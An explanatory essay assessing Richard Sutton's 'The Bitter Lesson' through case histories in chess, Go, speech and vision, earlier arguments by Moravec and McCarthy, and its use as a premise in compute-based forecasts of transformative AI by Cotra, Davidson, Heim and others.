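# The bitter lesson as a premise in compute-based AI forecasting

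## What does the bitter lesson claim?

The bitter lesson is the thesis that AI methods able to exploit growing computing power eventually outperform methods that have researchers' own knowledge of a problem built into them. Sutton (2019) named the thesis in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short post published on his personal website on 13 March 2019. He called the lesson bitter because the winning approach is often one that experts in the field did not want to win.

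Richard Sutton is a professor of computer science at the University of Alberta and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for that work. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

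The thesis is useful to forecasters because computing power is easier to predict than ideas. If more computing power reliably produces more capable AI, a forecaster can estimate how much a given capability requires and when someone will be able to afford that much, and so predict when the capability will arrive. This method is called compute-centric forecasting. Sutton makes several claims in his essay without separating them, and they support the method to different degrees.

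### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs, here mostly to train an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one FLOP. Multiplying a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers by a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about two million FLOP. Forecasters usually compare amounts of compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

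Search means working through possible courses of action and comparing where they lead. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, according to physicist Michael Nielsen's notes on Sutton's essay. Learning means adjusting a program's internal numbers using data or experience, so nobody has to write in the answers. AlphaZero, a later system from DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself.

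Sutton's two main examples of general methods are search and learning. A general method is not specific to a single domain and keeps improving as compute grows. A faster machine lets the same program look further ahead or play more practice games. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton recalled that older AI researchers called such techniques "weak methods" because they did not use human knowledge of the subject, and called systems that did use it "strong".

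Deep Blue, which Sutton cites as an example of search, also had a good deal of chess knowledge built in. For instance, its designers programmed it to give a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn about half the credit of a rook on an open file. Nielsen counts roughly 8,000 features of this general kind in Deep Blue's evaluation of positions.

An inductive bias is an assumption, looser than a rule, that steers a learning system toward some solutions before it has seen any data. The standard example is convolution, used in image-recognising networks, in which one small filter slides across the whole picture. The designer assumes that a cat in the left corner should look like a cat in the right corner. A filter covering three by three pixels has nine adjustable weights, which the network reuses at every position. Without that assumption, a layer connecting each pixel of a 100-by-100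 image to each of 10,000 outputs would have 100 million weights.

### Four claims in one essay

Sutton argues that AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, he says, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even hinders progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposing approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

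He supports this with chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical programs that did far more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, but neural networks that learned their own features later outperformed them. Sutton had been describing this pattern for years. His undated slides *Creating Human-level AI*, which include a chart of Go programs running to 2014, already describe it in chess, Go, language and vision.

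Sutton's wording is stronger than his evidence. He bases "always" and "eventually" on four prominent cases, and he does not count the cases that went the other way or say how he would recognise one. Whether he reads his own four correctly is a separate question. He has since put the claim more modestly, telling Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and that what held for 70 years need not hold for the next 70. Anyone who projects the pattern forward therefore needs a reason to think it will continue.

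Sutton writes that the "ultimate reason" for the pattern is Moore's law, or more exactly the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. (Moore's law in the narrow sense is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) He argues that researchers work as if the compute available to them were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

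Sutton's slides use a doubling time of 18 months for computer power per $1,000. At that rate, compute grows fourfold during a three-year project and about a thousandfold in fifteen years. Suppose a researcher writes a clever rule by hand that is worth as much as a tenfold speed-up. The researcher beats the competition during the project and for a while afterwards, but then falls far behind anyone whose program can use the whole thousandfold gain. Sutton also gives reasons why researchers fail to switch in time: working on one approach takes hours away from the other, people become attached to their approach, and programs full of special knowledge grow complicated in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

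This is the claim a forecaster needs most, and one of its two conditions is that compute keeps getting cheaper. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year towards twenty. Nielsen also expected Moore's law to decline gradually, but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He also pointed out that organisations might spend more on training. That would increase the compute in use without lowering its price, so it falls outside the mechanism Sutton described, even though it has the same effect on the systems.

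The other condition is that someone finds a method that uses the compute well. In the passage on speech recognition, Sutton says that knowledge-based work proved a waste once massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Someone had to think of the hidden Markov model, the statistical technique behind the winning speech programs; cheap compute did not produce it. The causal claim explains why methods that use compute well overtake the others once they exist, but it does not predict when the next such method will appear.

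Sutton draws on this history and mechanism to advise researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can find and capture the complexity of the world. The slides describe this as a choice between design, in which engineers copy how they believe their own minds work, and meta-design, in which they supply general principles and let computation and data determine the rest.

Sutton does not mean "only" literally, since that would rule out almost everything engineers do. Near the start of the essay, he grants that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to. He repeated the point to Patel, saying that starting from human knowledge and adding scalable methods afterwards is never bad in principle but has always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked in. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence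 in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he predicted in the lecture, held at MIT, that future textbooks will recommend building in "some good domain knowledge", alongside the larger instruction to let systems develop their own.

Brooks cited convolution as a refutation of the bitter lesson, since human designers built it into vision networks and a network that had to learn the same thing from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation. But Sutton himself had listed convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep. They agree on that fact, but Sutton emphasizes how much hand-built machinery vision researchers threw away, while Brooks emphasizes how much human ingenuity remained in the choice of network, the training procedure and the labelled data. Sutton's advice is best read as a rule of thumb about where effort is most productive over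 decades, because a strict ban on building in human knowledge would rule out convolution too.

The claim about minds is the boldest of the four and has the least support. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. In his view, these are all part of an endlessly complex outside world, so nobody could finish programming them into a system. He gives no separate evidence for this claim in the essay. At MIT he gave part of an argument for it, saying that the world contains other people and agents whose minds are as complex as one's own, and that no agent could model them fully.

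The essay is also somewhat inconsistent about symmetries. Convolution exploits one, since an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture, yet Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out. A softer claim, that hand-written content will always fall short of what a capable mind needs, is plausible, but it leaves open how much a few well-chosen assumptions might help. Sutton does not think that the machinery for acquiring a mind's contents must also be complicated. He told the MIT audience that the core of an AI system might fit in about five pages of code.

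### What the essay leaves out

Sutton's essay gives no timeline. Nielsen complained that its word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which leaves open what anyone should do in the next five or ten years. In his slides, Sutton gives a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never comes, and he presents these odds as an educated guess. A chart of Moore's law follows directly, but no calculation connects it to the odds. In July 2026 he told a conference in China that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even twenty years, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026).

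"The Bitter Lesson" also contains no scaling law, meaning a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Sutton says that general methods win "by a large margin", but he doesn't say how much better a system becomes with ten times the compute. Without a figure like that, a forecaster cannot turn a compute budget into a level of ability.

Sutton also never says in the essay that present methods are enough. The scaling hypothesis, which holds that enlarging a suitable existing architecture will suffice for general intelligence, is a much stronger claim than any he makes there. He recommends two broad classes of technique but leaves open which methods within them will succeed. He also rejects the scaling hypothesis. When he announced Oak Lab, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said that they needed fundamentally new ideas,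 and he doubts that large language models lead to general intelligence at all.

Finally, the essay does not imply that algorithms are unimportant. Search and learning are algorithms, and the slides show how much difference a new one can make. They show Go programs improving steadily after Monte Carlo tree search arrived around 2005. This method judges a move by sampling many continuations of the game. Sutton extended the trend line and projected a computer world champion in 2025. But in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined that kind of search with trained neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

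### Moravec's argument of 1976

Long before Sutton wrote, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford, had used computing power to put a date on future AI progress. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), completed on 12 May 1976, argued that weak computers were a major reason for AI's disappointing progress. Moravec first argued that intelligence could not be all that hard to construct, because it had evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. He then wrote that "With enough power anything will fly," comparing AI to early aviation, where a weak engine made every design problem severe but a strong one could make up for clumsy wings.

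Moravec then estimated the shortfall in two ways. Judging from the wiring of the retina, he supposed that the human visual system applies about a thousand successive simple operations to a million-point image ten times a second, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took about 160 seconds for each one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow, or at least 100,000 times too slow if the brain's method was wasteful. His second estimate assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion bits a second. He put the PDP-10 at no more than ten million bits a second. The ratio is about four million, though he spoke of a factor of a million.

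Moravec based the date on the cost of an electronic function, which had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors spread into consumer goods, and the usual tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small machines, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. After this thousandfold gain, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, which put human equivalence "within reach" around 1986.

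No machine in 1986 came near that requirement, but the form of the argument lasted. It takes a requirement from the brain and a price curve, and finds the year in which they meet. Moravec's 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* estimated the requirement again and explicitly stated the underlying premise that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Moravec also drew the Moore's law chart in Sutton's slides that year.

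Within weeks, the essay drew a sharp reply from John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led the field at Stanford. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and were merely too slow to run. McCarthy called this "simply false". He argued that if speed were the only obstacle, someone could already have demonstrated human-level vision on a slow computer. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture as fully as the human visual system does in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and researchers had already used several times that much computer time.

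Moravec's essay contains the basis for an answer. He thought computing power would also help people find the right methods, because researchers could try competing schemes that then needed too much computation to run, and the results would suggest improvements. A program that takes two days per picture may be possible to run once but far too slow to develop. McCarthy partly conceded this, saying that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

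## Does the history of AI bear the lesson out?

When Moravec and McCarthy argued in 1976 over whether AI lacked computing power or ideas, neither had many finished systems to point to. Sutton could draw on chess, Go, speech and vision, and the engineers behind several of the winning programs left accounts of what went into them. He is broadly right that in these four fields, methods that could use more compute overtook methods that relied on human knowledge. But the winning programs contained far more human knowledge than his essay suggests, and the speech contest of the 1970s did not go the way he describes.

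### Chess

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that their machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match, with a highest sustained speed of 330 million. That average is about 180 times the speed of its predecessor, Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. The speed came from 480 chips that could only play chess. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and follow some lines much further.

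So far this fits Sutton's description of "massive, deep search", but the evaluation function, which scores positions where the search stops, fits it less well. The team created and tuned most of its roughly 8,000 features by hand, and used automatic tools in only two instances. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with help from three others, compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions. In positions outside the book, statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine toward moves that strong players had favoured.

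An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and raised the feature count from about 6,400 to over 8,000, so the result cannot show which change mattered more. But the engineers judged the search good enough already and spent "the vast majority" of the months between the matches on the evaluation function. They left the parallel search code largely alone, although they estimated that the full system used its processors at only 8 to 12% efficiency. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) called speed "secondary", though still important. The design slides for Hot Chips, a chip designers' conference, set the goal of building in every evaluation term from the chess books.

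Knowledge and computation did not conflict in Deep Blue, although Sutton says they tend to. In an ordinary chess program, each new evaluation feature slows the search a little. Deep Blue's chips took a fixed time to evaluate a position, so the designers could add chess knowledge without slowing the search.

A narrower version of Sutton's claim survives. The researchers who lose in his account wanted programs to play as people do, by looking at few moves and understanding them well. Deep Blue did beat that approach, but it did not show that search could work without help from experts. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to it on the computers of 1997.

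Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop and now the strongest in the world, did eventually replace its hand-written evaluation. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, in August 2020 its developers added a small neural network to score positions in place of the formula that experts had written. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network took 63% of the points, a lead of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale. The old evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network by the time the developers deleted it in August 2023, according to the project's wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release to rely on neural networks alone.

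In chess, then, Sutton's "eventually" came more than two decades after Kasparov's defeat. People have kept adding chess knowledge since. The network is fast because its designers exploited the fact that a typical move changes only part of the input. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, released that September, removed the redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. People devised these inputs, though training sets their weights. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points over their predecessors, though other changes contributed.

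Stockfish is ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, although Leela has less chess knowledge built in and should be ahead by Sutton's argument. The results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* show that Stockfish has won the last twelve seasons of the main championship for chess programs, beating Leela in ten of those finals. In the season that ended in April 2026, Leela did not reach the final, and Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41. The champion is still a hybrid 29 years after Deep Blue, but its developers train its networks on many billions of positions evaluated by Leela, the more general program.

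### Go

Go is Sutton's best case, because DeepMind built a series of programs and took human knowledge out of them in stages.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Silver and colleagues first trained a network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time when its inputs included features the designers had worked out from the rules and tactics of Go, and 55.7% of the time with only the raw board and the move history. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%. The hand-made features therefore added 1.3 percentage points, and most of the improvement over the earlier result came from elsewhere, though Silver and colleagues also found that small gains in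 accuracy made a large difference to playing strength.

The team then had the network improve by playing against earlier versions of itself, after which it won more than 80% of its games against the network that had learned only from people. But the human-trained network was better at proposing moves inside the full program, which also used search, so human games were still helping in 2016. Silver and colleagues supposed this was because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while self-play settles on a single best one. Self-play did produce the better network for judging who was winning.

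In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from self-play, starting from random settings. DeepMind dropped the human games, the hand-made inputs and the "rollouts", quick simulated games in which simple patterns had guided the moves. The new program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a 100-game match. Master used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs. AlphaGo Zero also needed less computing power during play than the version that beat Lee Sedol, running on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips instead of 48, so better algorithms clearly accounted for much of the improvement over that version.

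DeepMind listed the knowledge of Go still built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had the rules and a scoring system. Its network received the board as a 19-by-19 grid, which suits convolution, and its training exploited the fact that a position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. The program also depended on tree search, a human invention. Without search, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055.

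Later programs relied on less built-in human knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm. AlphaZero no longer made use of rotations and reflections of the board, which does not work in chess. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which looked ahead using its own learned model of how a game unfolds instead of the rules. It matched superhuman play in the board games and set a new standard on 57 Atari video games. MuZero still searched a tree of moves, and it still relied on the game itself for the legal moves in the current position and the winner.

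Sutton writes that the early efforts to use human knowledge in Go "proved irrelevant, or worse". It is fair to call them irrelevant to the final system, but the programs that reached strong amateur level before AlphaGo relied on hand-made features to guide their search, and AlphaGo itself began by imitating human players.

### Speech

Sutton's account of speech recognition is the least accurate of the four. DARPA ran its speech understanding programme from 1971 to 1976 and asked for systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Only Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets.

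Harpy's builders gave it a lot of human knowledge: a grammar of permitted sentences, the pronunciations of every word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. They compiled this into a single network of about 15,000 states. To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched the network for the path that best matched the sound, keeping only the most promising paths at each step, a method now known as beam search.

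Sutton credits the win to hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the audible product of a chain of hidden states, with a probability for each step from one state to the next. James Baker's Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, worked that way. Harpy took over Dragon's idea of one large network but left out the probabilities of moving between states. Its efficient search through a uniform network beat more elaborate designs, including Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, in which separate modules of expertise posted their guesses to a shared "blackboard". The result therefore supports Sutton's claim about search but not statistical learning, because Harpy lacked Dragon's transition probabilities and searched through hand-made knowledge.

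That victory came later, after Baker and a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek developed hidden Markov models during the 1970s. By the end of the 1980s these were the standard method. They improved with more recordings and more computation, as Sutton says, but they still used hand-written pronunciation dictionaries. Neural networks took over most of the remaining parts in the 2010s. Sutton is right about the long-run trend, but he treats a contest that ended in 1976 and a change that took at least another decade as a single event.

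### Vision, and where the ingenuity went

Before 2012, a typical system for recognising objects summarised each picture with hand-designed features, and a fairly simple learning program then sorted the summaries into categories. SIFT, the best known of these features, finds distinctive points in an image and describes each by the directions in which brightness changes around it. The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet competition, which *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) briefly recounts. AlexNet, a convolutional network that learned its own features, left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures. Its rivals' error rates were more than 10 percentage points higher.

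Kunihiko Fukushima described a forerunner of convolutional networks in 1980, and researchers were training the networks themselves by the end of that decade. To train a large one, they still needed fast enough graphics processors and a big collection of labelled pictures. The wait for processors supports Sutton's mechanism, in which a method that can use compute succeeds once enough compute is available, but the need for labelled pictures doesn't support it, because people had to do the labelling.

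Brooks's central argument in his reply of 19 March 2019 was that engineers had moved human knowledge into the networks, the training and the labelled data, rather than removing it. His example was colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. A network trained for self-driving cars had misread a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks argued that no person would do that, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the link between a pixel's value and an object's true colour is complicated, and tens of millions of training pictures had not been enough to teach it. Someone could assemble a better training set, but Brooks thought this would build in human knowledge as surely as programming a colour-constancy stage would. He called the claim that AI was succeeding without people a "sleight of hand".

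Brooks concluded that researchers should compare the total cost of each solution, including design work, labelling, electricity, special chips and the budgets that were putting large training runs beyond the reach of university departments.

The best answer to Brooks is that the ingenuity did move, but to places where more compute makes it more useful. Deep Blue's rule about rooks behind pawns is no better on a faster computer, while a training procedure like AlphaGo Zero's produces better play as computers get faster, without further work from its inventors. People can also reuse this second kind of ingenuity on other problems. DeepMind based AlphaGo Zero's network on the best image-recognition networks of the time, and Stockfish's developers took their network design from computer shogi. A fair estimate of the total resources behind a system would divide the design effort among all the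 problems it serves.

A reader who commented on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge so that it rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. Convolution comes close to doing this, but SIFT does not, because it discards most of the image before learning starts, and later training cannot recover the lost information.

This answer works better for architecture and training procedures than for labels. Labelling a second million pictures takes about as much human work as labelling the first, even if computation gets cheaper. Brooks was therefore largely right about labels for the image recognition of 2019. Games don't have this problem, because the rules determine who won and so label every finished game without human work. Stockfish's threat inputs show that the older, domain-specific kind of knowledge can still improve play at the highest level, even in an engine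 trained on billions of positions.

### Four wins as evidence

Sutton picked his four cases knowing how they had turned out. Two of them are board games, where a computer can generate as much practice as its computing power allows and can tell exactly who has won. Few problems outside games have both of these features.

Nielsen notes that the list leaves out operating systems and pocket calculators, which run on explicit, human-designed instructions. Nobody makes them by training a network to behave like one. He also says that human understanding has contributed far more than Moore's law to progress in factoring large whole numbers. Nielsen calls the reply that these are not AI problems "defining the problem away", because it reserves the name AI for problems on which explicit methods struggle. Part of his example is dated, since language models now write a great deal of software. But they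 still write explicit code, which users run instead of asking a network to imitate it.

Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, raises another objection to the chess case. Researchers took up chess because they thought a machine would need something like human intelligence to play it well, and they used winning only to measure progress. Massive search won without that intelligence, so on this view the knowledge-based researchers were beaten at something that was not quite their goal. Bailey accepts that in speech and vision the measure and the goal are the same, because people want systems that recognise words and objects. Speech and vision are therefore stronger evidence for forecasts of useful AI, although Sutton describes one of them less accurately than any of his other cases.

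The list also omits general methods that failed. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to handle any problem stated as a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted steps. It solved puzzles but could not cope with larger problems, where the number of possible steps grew too quickly. Such disappointments helped turn the field toward expert knowledge in the 1970s. Another example is RLGO, a Go program that Sutton helped develop at Alberta. It learned by self-play to weigh small patterns of stones, but reached only a weak amateur level.

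A defender of the lesson can say that these methods came too early and had too little compute. That is at least partly true of self-play in Go, although AlphaGo also needed deep networks and a better form of search. But a defender can say the same of every general method that fails, since whenever hand-built knowledge is ahead, they can claim that the long run has not arrived.

The bare claim that general methods eventually win rules out very little. Suppose that a hand-built program scores 100 on some test and never improves, while a general one scores 40 and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The general program catches up after compute has grown a millionfold. If the budget is fixed and compute per dollar doubles every 18 months, as on Sutton's slides, that takes about 30 years. With a gain of only 2 points per tenfold increase, it would take 150. These numbers are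 invented, but any method that keeps improving will eventually pass one that has stopped. The lesson's substantive claims are that hand-built methods do stop improving, that methods that scale better exist, and that they overtake the hand-built ones soon enough to matter. All three need historical evidence, and in Sutton's cases the general methods often took 20 years or more to overtake.

Evidence against the bitter lesson would be a task where compute grew for decades and able researchers tried general methods, yet the hand-built approach held or widened its lead. Factoring looks somewhat like this, if it counts. Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, suggested a similar limit in 2020s physics and biology. He thought the lesson applied more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics, and credited rapid progress in protein folding and molecular dynamics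 to combining machine learning with known symmetries. Controlled tests of such built-in assumptions can provide better evidence on this than the historical record can.

Deciding which method counts as general is also difficult. Sutton counts Deep Blue as general because it used search, although its chips had what amounted to a chessboard built into their circuits. Hidden Markov models were the general method of the 1980s, but by the 2010s they looked like the hand-engineered system that neural networks were replacing.

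In an unresolved argument in computer vision, both sides accept the bitter lesson but draw opposite advice from it. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT described three-dimensional models of a scene as the sort of "hand-crafted" representation that the bitter lesson warns against. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a paper from Brown University, counters that three-dimensional shape is a physical quantity that instruments such as CT scanners can measure, so those measurements are raw data. It adds that programs for generating 3D objects learn from fewer than a million examples, while image generators need billions of pictures.

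One solution is to define a general method as one whose measured performance is still rising as compute increases. Silver and colleagues made a similar measurement when they tested AlphaGo's strength on increasing numbers of processors. Anyone can apply this definition in advance, but it covers only the range of compute already tested. A method that is still improving at the top of that range may level off just beyond it.

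### An attempt at measurement

Yousefi and Collins made one of the few attempts to check the lesson against a systematic sample. They randomly sampled about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They then used three language models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to score each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five scales: learning over engineering, search over heuristics, scalability with computation, generality over specificity, and reliance on fundamental principles over imitation of human cognition.

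The marks for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, but the marks for search did not rise in the same way. Yousefi and Collins then compared each paper's total with how often other researchers had cited it. In every year before 2015, the total explained 5% or less of the variation in citations (measured on a logarithmic scale). In 2015 it explained 17%, and each extra mark out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. The total explained 13% of the variation in each of the next two years, 0.2% in 2021 and 9% in 2024. Yousefi and Collins write that it explained more than 15% in "some later years", but their results show this only for 2015.

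When Yousefi and Collins entered the five scales separately, higher scalability scores were usually associated with more citations. Higher search scores were associated with significantly fewer citations in most years from 2016 to 2021, which fits poorly with the bitter lesson, since search is one of its two main methods. But they warn against reading much into single scales, because papers that score high on one tend to score high on others.

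The study measures which ideas vision researchers adopted and cited, and researchers can adopt an idea because it is fashionable rather than because it is right. No human experts checked the scores. The three models' scores agreed moderately well on four of the scales and hardly at all on fundamental principles. A more serious problem is that Yousefi and Collins's instructions to the models list deep learning and neural networks as examples of learning, and deep learning again as an example of generality. A paper could therefore score well simply by using the method that had become dominant by 2024. Testing Sutton's claim itself would require comparing the performance of both kinds of method at several levels of compute, on tasks chosen before the outcome was known.

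## Why did forecasters adopt it as a premise?

Forecasters adopted Sutton's idea without such a test. Between 2020 and 2023, several used the claim that compute drives AI progress to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some cited "The Bitter Lesson" as evidence. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built the most detailed models, credited people other than Sutton and based their arguments on the brain's computing power and trends in machine learning.

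### How the idea spread

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Cotra described forecasts from the 1990s that she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Like Moravec, those forecasters combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with a price curve. They expected general AI once a computer that powerful cost $1,000 or $10,000, which usually meant between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out the large cost of finding a brain-like program for that computer to run, which in modern AI means paying for training.

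GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, persuaded some observers that training on a large enough scale might find such a program. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) had expected the gains from size to fade at around 100 billion parameters. Instead, GPT-3's prediction error followed the trend set by smaller models, and it could learn new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to. Branwen had been highly sceptical of such arguments in the 2000s, but concluded in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". Branwen looked to Moravec for dates, because Moravec's old price curves had put the first sub-human systems in the 2020s.

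*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) turned the premise into a detailed model. Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls her report the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra writes that the report emerged from discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI.

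*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) used a similar approach to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of human cognitive work to automating all of it. Davidson opens the main text of his *Takeoff speeds report* by thanking Carl Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas". Both models share Sutton's emphasis on compute, but neither depends on his essay.

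Other forecasters cited Sutton directly. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, titled one section "The Bitter Lesson" and presented the essay as one of several reasons to think that compute largely determines what AI can do. Matthew Barnett (2023) of the research group Epoch AI, in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, cited Sutton as historical evidence that researchers had looked for the right theory of intelligence but had repeatedly got impressive results only once computing was cheap enough for simple techniques to work. Using this and other arguments, he put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%. The link has since appeared in teaching material such as CeSIA's *Forecasting*, part of an AI safety textbook, which moves directly from scaling laws and the bitter lesson to predicting where AI is headed.

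### The lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Heim describes the scaling hypothesis as similar to the bitter lesson, although Sutton accepts only the lesson. According to what Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers find an architecture that scales well, they only have to train ever larger versions of it for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. Branwen's examples of such architectures include convolution and self-attention, the mechanism that lets GPT-3 relate each word to the words before it.

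Branwen also describes a weak scaling hypothesis and attributes it to DeepMind as of 2020. On this view, general AI will consist of many parts, each large and expensive to train, and researchers still have to invent them one by one. Compute matters partly because it helps them search for the right algorithms, which is close to what Moravec argued in 1976.

If the strong hypothesis is true and a suitable architecture already exists, the date when advanced AI arrives depends mostly on the price of compute. If only the weak one is true, the date also depends on how long the necessary inventions take, which can't be predicted from compute prices. Sutton's lesson is compatible with both hypotheses, so a forecaster who relies on the strong one needs other evidence for it.

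### Why compute and not something else

Part of the appeal was practical. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. The answer would affect how much it spent on AI risk and how specific its bets could be. She found people split between those who thought brain-sized computers were already cheap and general AI could come any day, and those who thought deep learning would never produce it and put it some 70 years away. She wanted a way to spread probability over the years in between.

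Compute suited that purpose because it has a standard unit. Heim says it is probably the easiest input to AI progress to estimate, and Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Cotra's report makes the same point, noting that data and algorithms have no standard units. Ease of estimation is a good reason to measure compute, but it does not show that compute matters most.

Even compute is hard to extrapolate. OpenAI researchers found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Heim and his collaborators extended the data to mid-2021, covering 57 systems going back to 1957, and found a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012. Over five years, compute would grow about 200,000-fold at the faster rate and about 800-fold at the slower one. Heim warned that the dataset was incomplete, that most of its figures were estimates and that the choice of systems affected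 the result.

A stronger reason is that compute has changed more than anything else. According to Epoch AI's guide, it had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown only 44-fold since 2012. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first tracks the largest training runs on any task and the second measures how much less compute a program needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet. Heim thought the 44-fold figure was probably too low.

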